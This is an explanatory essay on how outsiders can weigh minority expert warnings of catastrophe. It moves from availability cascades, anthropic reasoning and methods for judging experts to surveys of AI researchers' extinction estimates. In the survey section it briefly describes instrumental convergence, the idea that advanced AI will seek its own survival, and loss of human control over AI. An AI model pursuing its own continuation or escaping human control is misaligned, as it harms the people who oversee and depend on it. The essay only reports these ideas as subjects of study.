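Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a pit where a chemical company had buried 21,000 tons of waste. The pit overflowed in 1976, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. Federal officials did not consider these levels a threat, but newspapers printed alarming stories, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours. In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it. Reviewers later discredited the study. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but the panel had little influence. The authorities moved more than 900 families, and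 Congress created a national clean-up programme that had received $13.6 billion by 1994.

Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had shown Love Canal to be a significant risk to anyone. Later evidence is more mixed. Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*, reported that the state's preliminary findings showed higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer among former residents. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* says the results published in 2009, covering more than 6,000 people, showed no special tendency to early death, cancer or birth defects. Both summaries could be fair, since a group can have higher rates of two cancers without having more cancer overall.

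The case of Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, fits the theory better. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that it would cause cancer in one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children. The group wanted the story to "achieve a life of its own", and the television programme *60 Minutes* covered it with a backdrop of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Kuran and Sunstein report that the Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the group's figure. A United Nations panel thought even this was too high, but two scientists they cite in a footnote maintained that the alarm had rested on solid science. Halfway through a study in January 1989, Alar's own manufacturer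 had found no extra tumours in rodents given moderate amounts of Alar, but more in those given high doses of UDMH, a carcinogen that makes up about 1% of the product.

Andreessen, in a post also titled *Availability Cascades*, calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. The idea is useful, but it applies to reassurance as well as alarm. Kuran and Sunstein say that businesses run availability campaigns too, and scientists who fear being called alarmist may keep quiet, as Hansen thought climate researchers had. Kuran and Sunstein also say that these campaigns often do good by forcing neglected problems into the open, and that people with considerable information of their own may resist the pressure to go along.

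Coxon's resignation had several marks of a cascade: one vivid event, an enormous audience and a run of colleagues joining in. The theory gives an outsider good reason to ignore the 110 million views, and a reason not to treat the nine warnings Zeteo collected as nine independent findings. It applies much less to Hubinger, who leads research on the subject and was not relying on the crowd for his information.

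### Predictions of the end

Shendruk points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. An easy reply is that nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any record we could find would contain only failures.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this point for natural disasters. Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each had an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption in the past million years, and people had a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption. Eruptions would strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50. People could study the rocks on those 50 planets and the 500 without eruptions, so only 9% of the planets with observers would show traces of an eruption, although the true chance was 50%. The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and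 colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They restrict the argument mainly to natural hazards whose frequency scientists infer from traces on Earth. Counting asteroids directly with telescopes largely avoids the problem.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out half of the evidence, because long survival is itself a sign that the danger is low. Suppose that ten such periods have passed, the rocks show one eruption, and the chance of an eruption per period is either 10% or 50%. Life lasts all ten periods on about 39% of the safer planets but on only 0.25% of the dangerous ones, so survival favours the safer kind by about 154 to 1. Among planets where life did last, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common on the dangerous ones, which is the effect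 Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, survival and the record favour the safer kind by about 40 to 1. One head in ten coin tosses would favour a 10% chance of heads over a 50% chance by the same amount.

Thomas's argument seems right, but it depends on a disputed principle about how people should reason when an event affects how many observers there will be. In *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), Turchin accepts the survivorship effect but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years.

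By Thomas's reasoning, the failed prophecies give some reason to discount new warnings of extinction. If 50 prophecies had each carried a real 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a 0.5% chance of outliving them all, so the prophets evidently had no special insight. But a failed date worked out from scripture is little evidence against a warning based on how AI models behave in tests, and sceptics who hold that extinction by AI has no reference class cannot then group it with religious prophecies. Humanity's long survival is strong evidence about natural hazards such as volcanoes and asteroids, but almost none about a technology a few years old. If natural hazards had a one-in-14,000 chance of wiping out humans each year, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the roughly 200,000 years they have existed.

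### How much to take off

If an expert has no method for estimating a risk, that is a reason to treat the estimate as vaguer, but only sometimes as lower. An outsider can reasonably read "10%" as a range from well below 1% to well above 10%, and should read another expert's 0.1% just as loosely. Past prophecies that failed justify hardly any discount on a new kind of danger.

Selection can justify a large discount. It cut the worried engineers' weight fivefold, and would cut it less if some of their worry came from the inspection. Cascades justify counting repeated warnings once and ignoring how frightened the public is, but they don't weaken the original evidence. The two corrections overlap. If researchers in a close-knit community share fears because they absorbed them from each other, an outsider who discounts their warnings for selection and again for a cascade may be correcting for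 the same fault twice.

Generous discounting might cut a minority's estimate from 10% to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would have drastic implications for policy if officials took the figure at face value. A sceptic who wants to dismiss the warning altogether therefore needs another argument. The sceptic could present evidence that the feared mechanism would not work, which would lower the estimate far more than any doubt about the people who made it. Or the sceptic could argue that a government must be able to explain its reasons to those it restricts, however large the risk is.

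## Judging who is warning

Corrections for selection and cascades apply to a whole camp at once. Another approach is to ask how each expert came to their view. On this view, three engineers who drilled into a dam count for more than fifty who only read about it, so an expert minority can deserve more weight than the majority.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

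Arguments are the hardest evidence to use, because an expert's case rests mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which outsiders cannot check. But a listener can still learn from how a debate goes. If one engineer answers every objection and the other answers none, the listener has some reason to think the first knows more, even without understanding concrete. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since well-coached witnesses have them too.

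Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because a degree shows that earlier experts judged the holder competent. An expert's interests are often the easiest evidence to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to see, and it makes the field's agreement less informative.

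Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Novices can check some of an expert's claims because what only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to judge later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it happens. People with proven records can then vouch for others, including those they trained.

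### What one more believer adds

Condorcet's theorem makes agreement powerful when experts judge independently. Goldman works out what one more believer is worth when they may not. Suppose an engineer reports a crack 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is none. The report is four times as likely if the crack is real, so it multiplies the odds of a crack by four. If a second engineer agrees, the odds go up by a further factor:

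P(second agrees | first reports a crack, crack real) / P(second agrees | first reports a crack, no crack)

A blind follower always agrees, so the agreement multiplies the odds of a crack by 1 and adds nothing. The same is true of a colleague who agrees 80% of the time whether or not the crack is real. Agreement from a second engineer who drills separately and is as accurate as the first multiplies the odds by 4. If the second engineer only reviews the first one's measurements, and agrees 95% of the time when the crack is real and 40% when it is not, agreement multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Starting from even odds, the chance of a crack is 80% after the first report, and it stays there even if a thousand blind followers repeat the report. It rises to 90% if the reviewer agrees, or to 94% if the engineer who drilled separately agrees.

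Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

In 2006 the philosopher David Coady replied that followers usually choose whom to follow, and may choose well. His point fits Goldman's formula. Suppose half the senior engineers are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50%, and a junior follows the good ones 80% of the time and the poor ones 40%. The junior's agreement then multiplies the odds that the senior is right by about 1.4, because a senior who is right is more likely to be one of the good ones. Agreement from another senior who inspected separately would multiply them by about 2.3. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that experts who rely on a colleague seldom follow blindly. They consider whether the colleague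 is reliable and watch for reasons to doubt the result, so their agreement is still some evidence.

Both replies show that additional experts who share a belief usually add some evidence for it. But counting them is still not enough, since an outsider also has to find out how each expert came to agree.

### Looking people up

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust. She ranks speakers by expertise, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to leaders of the field in question, and gives much more weight to those who publish research in that field. She counts conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents as evidence against a speaker's honesty.

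She also asks whether speakers are accountable to their peers. Bad signs include refusing to share data, going to the press before making the case to other experts, and what she calls dialogic irrationality. This means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without replying to them. In her example, someone says that there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the first speaker repeats the claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the speaker hasn't responded to the palaeontologist's evidence.

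Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the great majority of a diverse field agrees, and then to accept the consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent. Her test case was climate change, where laypeople could find the consensus within a few clicks of a Wikipedia article. Her rule gives laypeople little reason to heed a warning from an expert minority, since they would suspend judgement until the field settled and then side with the majority.

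### The air in July 2020

The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads is a harder test for both philosophers. In early July 2020, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Morawska and Milton, 2020), an appeal supported by 239 scientists, urged health authorities to recognise that people could catch the virus by inhaling tiny droplets that hang in indoor air. The World Health Organization (WHO) held that the virus spread mainly in large droplets that soon fall to the floor, and it accepted airborne spread only during certain medical procedures. What could an ordinary reader have concluded at the time?

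Few readers could check the claim that a droplet five thousandths of a millimetre across would drift for tens of metres before it settled, but they could judge part of the argument without knowing any physics. Morawska and Milton admitted that the evidence for airborne infection was incomplete, but added that it was similarly incomplete for large droplets and contaminated surfaces, which official advice already covered. The Irish Times' *239 experts with one big claim*, a reprint of a New York Times report, included the WHO's answer. Benedetta Allegranzi, who led its work on infection control, agreed that nobody had directly demonstrated infection from surfaces with this virus, but said that similar viruses were known to spread that way. Morawska and Milton had also relied on similar viruses, including influenza, to argue for airborne spread. A reader could see that the WHO accepted this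 kind of reasoning for surfaces but wanted further evidence for air.

The WHO responded to the warning in a July 9 brief, quoted in AIHA's *WHO Considers Potential of Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Indoor Settings*. The agency conceded that short-range airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out", but said that droplets and surfaces could also explain the outbreaks there. These included outbreaks in restaurants and at choir practice (KPBS, 2020). Morawska and Milton had cited video from a Chinese restaurant in which researchers saw no contact between the infected diner and the people at other tables who caught the virus. Surfaces were therefore a poor explanation for that outbreak, but readers could not judge how typical it was.

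The number of supporters, 239, was less informative than it looked, because they all endorsed the same text, which 33 of them had helped to formulate and the others had reviewed, and nobody knew how many specialists would have refused to sign. Their variety was more informative. QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020), a press release from Morawska's university, reported that they came from 32 countries and worked in fields from virology and medicine to aerosol physics and building engineering. People with such different training are unlikely to have made the same mistake merely by learning from the same teachers.

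Credentials were harder to use because the two sides belonged to different fields. On Anderson's ladder, an aerosol physicist ranks near the top on how far droplets travel, but much lower on how patients usually become infected. The reverse is true of the infection-control specialists who advised the WHO. A reader would have had to decide which field the question belonged to, and much of the experts' argument was about that.

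Morawska and Milton reported no conflicts of interest. Mary-Louise McLaws, an epidemiologist on the WHO's infection-control committee, made a more telling remark. She favoured looking at airflow again but said, "we would have to be prepared to change a lot of what we do". People who have spent their careers promoting hand-washing may be slow to accept that it is not enough, just as ventilation engineers may be quick to see a ventilation problem. Paul Hunter, another committee member, worried that strict precautions without proof would make hospitals in poorer countries divert money from other programmes. His concern is a good reason to be careful about recommending expensive masks, but it is not evidence about how the virus spreads.

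The WHO's track record gave the warning modest support. It had endorsed face coverings later than most of its member states, and it still described transmission by people without symptoms as rare after other agencies had accepted that it was important. The people behind the appeal also did well on Anderson's test of accountability. In April, Morawska and 35 other experts had taken their case to the WHO, which arranged a meeting but did not change its advice. The journal accepted the appeal on June 30, before the newspaper story appeared.

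Later in 2020, Chagla, Hota and colleagues replied critically in the same journal with *Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*. They wrote that infection at more than two metres seemed rare at best among more than 10,000 patients in hospital in Canada and elsewhere. In one American hospital, staff were exposed to a patient 121 times without N95 respirators, which filter out fine particles, and only three caught the virus. In Singapore, 41 health workers attended a patient during risky procedures, six of them in N95s, and none was infected. This is real evidence, and the appeal did not address it. But the aerosol researcher Linsey Marr had pointed out in the newspaper report that hospital rooms tend to have good airflow, and Chagla and colleagues did not discuss the restaurant. They also granted that airborne spread was possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms and that ventilation helped.

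Although a careful reader could not have worked out what share of infections came through the air, they could have seen that the two sides largely agreed about crowded rooms and that the measures requested in the appeal included opening doors and windows. A head teacher about to reopen a school had to decide whether to open the windows, even if they followed Anderson's rule and suspended judgement.

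*Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Lewis, 2022) reports that on December 23, 2021, the WHO added the word "airborne" to its web page on how the disease spreads. The WHO's departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, later said that it should have acknowledged this "much earlier, based on the available evidence" (The Independent, *World Health Organisation chief admits key error*). The criteria therefore gave the right answer in this case. But people remember the appeal partly because it turned out to be right, and one success cannot show how many bad warnings would pass the same tests.

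### A checklist built from successes

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former American security officials, proposed a longer checklist in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They wanted to identify Cassandras, people who see a disaster coming and are ignored, like the prophetess in Greek myth. Their checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", has four parts:

- The issue: whether anything like it has happened before, whether the experts' consensus might be wrong, and whether the danger seems too big or outlandish to take in.
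- The audience: whether responsibility is spread over so many people that nobody acts, and whether the decision-makers can understand the subject.
- The warner: whether the person is a proven expert, reasons from data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm.
- The critics: whether they have staked careers on the old view, or are reluctant to speak before the proof is complete.

The July 2020 appeal does well on this list. Its signatories had data and expertise, and some of its critics had a professional stake in older methods.

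Clarke and Eddy drew their list of traits from seven disasters that someone had correctly warned about, among them Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They then applied it to seven people whose warnings were still unresolved, including Yudkowsky on AI. They did not test it on warnings that had proved false, so they could not tell which traits distinguish a Cassandra from a crank. Cranks also feel personally responsible and face critics with careers invested in the consensus.

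The omission could matter a good deal. If ten of every 100 warnings are sound, and the checklist fits eight of those ten and 36 of the 90 unsound ones, it catches 80% of the sound warnings, but a warning that fits has only an 18% chance of being sound. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst and one of the book's Cassandras, warned of trouble at Citigroup before the 2008 crash. In December 2010, with a reputation for seeing what others missed, she predicted a wave of defaults by American cities and states worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it never came.

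The checklist is more useful as a guide to why people ignore warnings. An official who notices that nobody is responsible for a danger has found a problem worth fixing, whether or not the warning is sound.

### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, judges experts by a test instead of by impressions of them. The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 5% chance of being above the high one, and an equal chance of being above or below the middle one.

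The analyst then counts where the true values fell. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true values should fall below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. To calculate it, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four places, where s is the share of true values that fell there and p is the expected share. The analyst then multiplies the total by twice the number of questions and looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.

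| Engineer | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Weighting by accuracy alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the very overconfident engineer's information score were double the other's, that engineer would get about a thousandth of the weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast does best on the test questions. The analyst then combines the experts' forecasts in a linear pool, using these weights instead of equal ones.

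In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method on 33 professional studies, calculating the weights from some of the test questions and scoring the result on the others. The weighted pool beat the plain average in 26 of the 33. It did better because its ranges were about twice as informative, though its statistical accuracy was somewhat lower. That is a good trade for most forecasts, but it may be a bad one for a warning of catastrophe, because narrowing the range removes some of the extreme outcomes that the warning is about. In an earlier check by Robert Clemen, the weighted pool did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

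The method works best where a danger has measurable precursors. Jonathan Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer, Cooke and colleagues used it in 2019 to combine the judgements of 22 ice-sheet specialists. They estimated at least a 5% chance that sea level would rise by more than two metres by 2100 under high emissions. The IPCC had declined to give coastal planners this kind of figure.

It is hard to write test questions that show which experts to trust about an unprecedented disaster. Researchers can test ice specialists on the state of the same ice sheets a few years from now, but no question with a known answer closely resembles human extinction. A test on next year's AI benchmarks would show who understands AI's progress, but it might not show at all who understands its dangers. Asking experts for 90% ranges on twenty questions also cannot show whether they can tell a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-10,000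 risk.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that doesn't require testing the experts. Everyone answers a yes-or-no question and also guesses what share of the others will say yes. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. If 40% say yes and the average guess was 25%, yes is "surprisingly popular" and the rule selects it, even though 60% said no.

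Suppose the engineers all know that about 40% of inspections would find something worrying in an unsafe dam, and 10% in a sound one. They don't know which kind of dam they have, so each guesses that between 10% and 40% of the group will report trouble, and the average guess is near 25%. If the dam is unsafe, 40% report trouble, which is more than the average guess, and if it is sound, only 10% do, which is less. Most engineers say the dam is sound in both cases, but comparing the share who report trouble with the average guess shows whether the majority is right.

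The rule also relies on the fact that people who know the right answer often know what others wrongly believe. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg say no, but they too expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the rule picks it. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and whether skin lesions were malignant. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

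The "surprisingly popular" rule mainly assumes that people know roughly how many would say yes if the answer were yes, and how many if it were no. That is hard to satisfy for a disaster without precedent. Nobody knows what share of AI researchers would expect catastrophe, whether or not it was coming. If a survey has already told everyone that a tenth of a field is worried, people will repeat that figure when they guess how many others are worried. A belief can also be surprisingly popular because its holders hide it. If 8% of doctors privately believed in a quack remedy and their colleagues guessed 3%, the rule would endorse the remedy. The rule also selects an answer without giving the probability that the town needs to compare with its action threshold.

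### Whether outsiders can do this

Several philosophers doubt that the public can judge experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that methods like Goldman's will not reliably give a novice a better-justified view. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which are, and suggests that this is our usual situation. Watson, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also holds that the public is not equipped to judge expert authority.

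A dispute in Ghana shows how hard it can be for the public to judge experts. In 2015 the country's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of Ebola vaccines, and the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences objected that one of them was unsafe. Both institutions had respected scientists, but outsiders could not easily tell which individuals stood behind either statement, so they had no one to place on Anderson's ladder. Most people heard about the dispute on the radio, along with a rumour that the trials were meant to spread the disease. Parliament suspended the trials, which received approval five months later but never took place.

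Anderson accepts part of the objection. She thinks people are able to judge experts but often not inclined to do it well, because of irresponsible news media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings threaten their values. That tendency does more damage than ordinary error, because people who distrust the same expert for the same political reason make the same mistake, like experts who all rely on one computer model.

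These doubts count most heavily against using the tests to pick a winner. An outsider can still use them to adjust the weights a little, in proportion to the strength of the evidence. Suppose the town gives the ten alarmed engineers a 10% chance of being right, then finds their spokesman evasive. If evasive spokesmen are twice as common among mistaken warners as among sound ones, the chance falls to about 5%. The town should still empty the reservoir, because the break-even chance for its stakes was about 1.8%. Getting below that would take evidence at least six times as likely if the ten are wrong as if they are right, and an outsider's impression of someone's character is almost never that strong. A contractor's drilling report could be, if neither camp had paid for it.

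## What surveys of AI researchers show

An outsider who judges Coxon or Hubinger carefully still won't know how many of their colleagues agree with them. Several teams have polled AI researchers to find out, and the share who were worried ranged from 3% to more than three-quarters, depending on whom the teams asked and how.

### Four questions about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group invited everyone it could reach who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the roughly 18,500 people who received an invitation, 2,778 (15%) responded, and each was paid $50.

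Nearly all respondents answered a question that asked them to assume machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Each respondent also received one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

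| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, supposing such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

The averages are two to three times the medians because some respondents gave very high figures. An outsider who prefers the linear pool would use the averages, 9% to 19%, while one who wants a typical researcher's view would use the medians, 5% to 10%.

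On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. On the direct questions, between 41% and 51% said 10% or more. Respondents differed in the probability they assigned, so the size of the worried group depends on the threshold, and at 5% it is the majority. Many of the worried were also optimistic overall. About 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

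Some of the answers are inconsistent. Extinction because humans cannot control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the average estimate for it should not be higher than the average for extinction caused by AI in general. It was higher, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is the availability heuristic, since a disaster with a named cause is easier to picture.

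Wording had a much larger effect on the same people's forecasts of AI progress. They gave even odds that machines could outdo people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. For the 2047 forecast, some respondents estimated the probability for given years, and others named the year for given probabilities. The first group put the event 34 years away and the second group 17. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower figures. Grace and colleagues thought that AI researchers' training might protect them from an effect of that size, but could not rule out a smaller one.

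AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. More than a year later, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the AI race, still gave 5% to 10% as the medians from surveys of AI researchers. The 2023 numbers therefore reflect opinion in the year GPT-4 came out. They may be less out of date than that suggests, because between the 2022 and 2023 rounds the forecast for machines outdoing people at every task moved 13 years closer while the medians for extinction did not change.

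### Do the questions assume the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American*, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

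The supposition probably did not inflate the figures. Of the four questions that mention extinction, only the one about long-run outcomes includes the supposition, and it produced the lowest average. The three direct questions suppose nothing about which machines will exist, and their averages ran from 14% to 19%. The results give more support to Dietterich's broader point. Respondents gave the worst future a lower probability when they had to divide 100% among good and bad futures than when extinction was the only outcome they were asked about.

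Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions never specify how AI would kill everyone. More detailed questions might have produced more careful answers, but also higher estimates, since the only question that named a cause, loss of control, drew the highest ones.

Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers regard extinction as a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Some critics distrust the survey's framing because AI Impacts has taken money from backers of effective altruism. Grace pointed out that she has written at length on the arguments against expecting extinction. She adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that half the respondents rated everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. She says the results refute the common assumption that nobody who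 works on AI worries about extinction, but she regards the numbers as rough estimates that justify closer study more than action based on the exact figures.

### The 85% who did not answer

The survey establishes only that about 1,000 published researchers, 5.5% of those invited, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The 38% figure describes the field only if the researchers who did not respond think much like those who did.

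AI Impacts gives several reasons to believe that the researchers who responded are representative of those it invited. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, so few people quit in protest. Even if everyone who quit had been among the least worried, and the least worried twentieth of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median estimate would still be 5%. Researchers who earned their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely to respond than others but gave higher estimates, so their underrepresentation, if anything, lowered the result.

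In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is AI Impacts' best evidence that the figure doesn't come from activists rushing to fill in the survey. But it also weakens the estimate, because respondents may be choosing 5% as a small round number, and their answers may have little to do with what they know about AI.

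Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, doubted the sample for other reasons. AI Impacts had not invited people who publish at the main AI ethics conferences. Mitchell received an invitation but ignored it because she seldom does extra work for strangers, and she guessed that the people who reply tend to be junior. AI Impacts' checks do not show whether senior researchers would have answered differently.

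### The main worry

A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam describes sorting 3,718 of the answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Existential risk came up in 3.4% of those answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for other misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for lost jobs.

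That heading leaves out some related fears. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, superintelligent or sentient systems in 2.0%, unspecified safety fears in 1.6% and the loss of human agency or meaning in 1.0%. The shares in Karanam's full list add up to about 137%, so an answer could fall under several headings, and these five headings together cover at most 12% of answers.

The UCL result and the 5% median can both be true because UCL's respondents ranked their worries, while the median comes from estimates of a probability. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other harm on the list.

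The question therefore does not support Karanam's conclusion that researchers are not concerned about existential risk, because a danger can worry most people without being anyone's main worry. But the UCL result casts some doubt on how seriously respondents meant their 5%. Anyone who multiplied a 5% chance by eight billion lives would get 400 million expected deaths, and would presumably name that before job losses. Either researchers, like most people, do not rank their worries by expected loss, or they have little confidence in the 5%.

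The UCL sample is no more reliable than the AI Impacts one. According to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, only 4% of those invited to the UCL survey replied, and the UCL team excluded about a fifth of completed surveys. Karanam acknowledges that sorting by hand leaves room for judgement, and also describes existential risk as a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" that has spread. Anyone who distrusts AI Impacts because of its funders has a similar reason to be cautious about the UCL results.

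### Specialists in the danger

Researchers who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, guests at an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the average was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which is the median among published AI researchers overall. Nine people answered 70% or more.

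Nearly everyone there had already decided that this danger was worth a career, so the 25% reflects the beliefs of a committed community and should not be taken as the view of AI researchers as a whole. Some of the guests' comments also show how much the words "or disempowerment" contributed to that figure. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control of their future. Others counted a handover of power as disempowerment only if human values were lost in the process. A newspaper that shortened the question to "extinction" would report a number that some respondents had explicitly rejected.

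*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on whether people who know more about AI are more worried about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading conference, and received 111 answers. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly ten were safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew certain ideas from machine learning and AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to seek things such as their own survival whatever their final goals are. Some 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

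Field concludes that safety advocates should begin by explaining their concepts. That would help if ignorance caused the lack of concern, but the survey cannot show that it does. People who already fear AI are likelier to read about the reasons to fear it, and the safety terms on Field's list come from writing by people who mostly share that fear. The concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning ideas. Still, if many unworried researchers have never met the main argument for the danger, their lack of worry is weak evidence against it, which matters to anyone inclined to follow the majority.

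Field's respondents also show how agreement can depend on the statement people are given. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent, since someone may think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to attend to it. But reported separately, the two figures would give different impressions of what the respondents believe.

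### Forecasts that depend on speed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 debate between AI specialists and proven forecasters, now polls a standing panel of AI experts, forecasters and members of the public. It surveyed the panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for a world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

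| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts who agree on how dangerous each of these worlds would be can therefore disagree about the overall risk because they expect progress at different speeds. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who accepted both medians for 2100 would put the risk at 9.2% with a 90% chance of rapid progress, and at 2.8% with a 10% chance. An outsider can look for evidence on the speed of progress more easily than for evidence on the end of the world.

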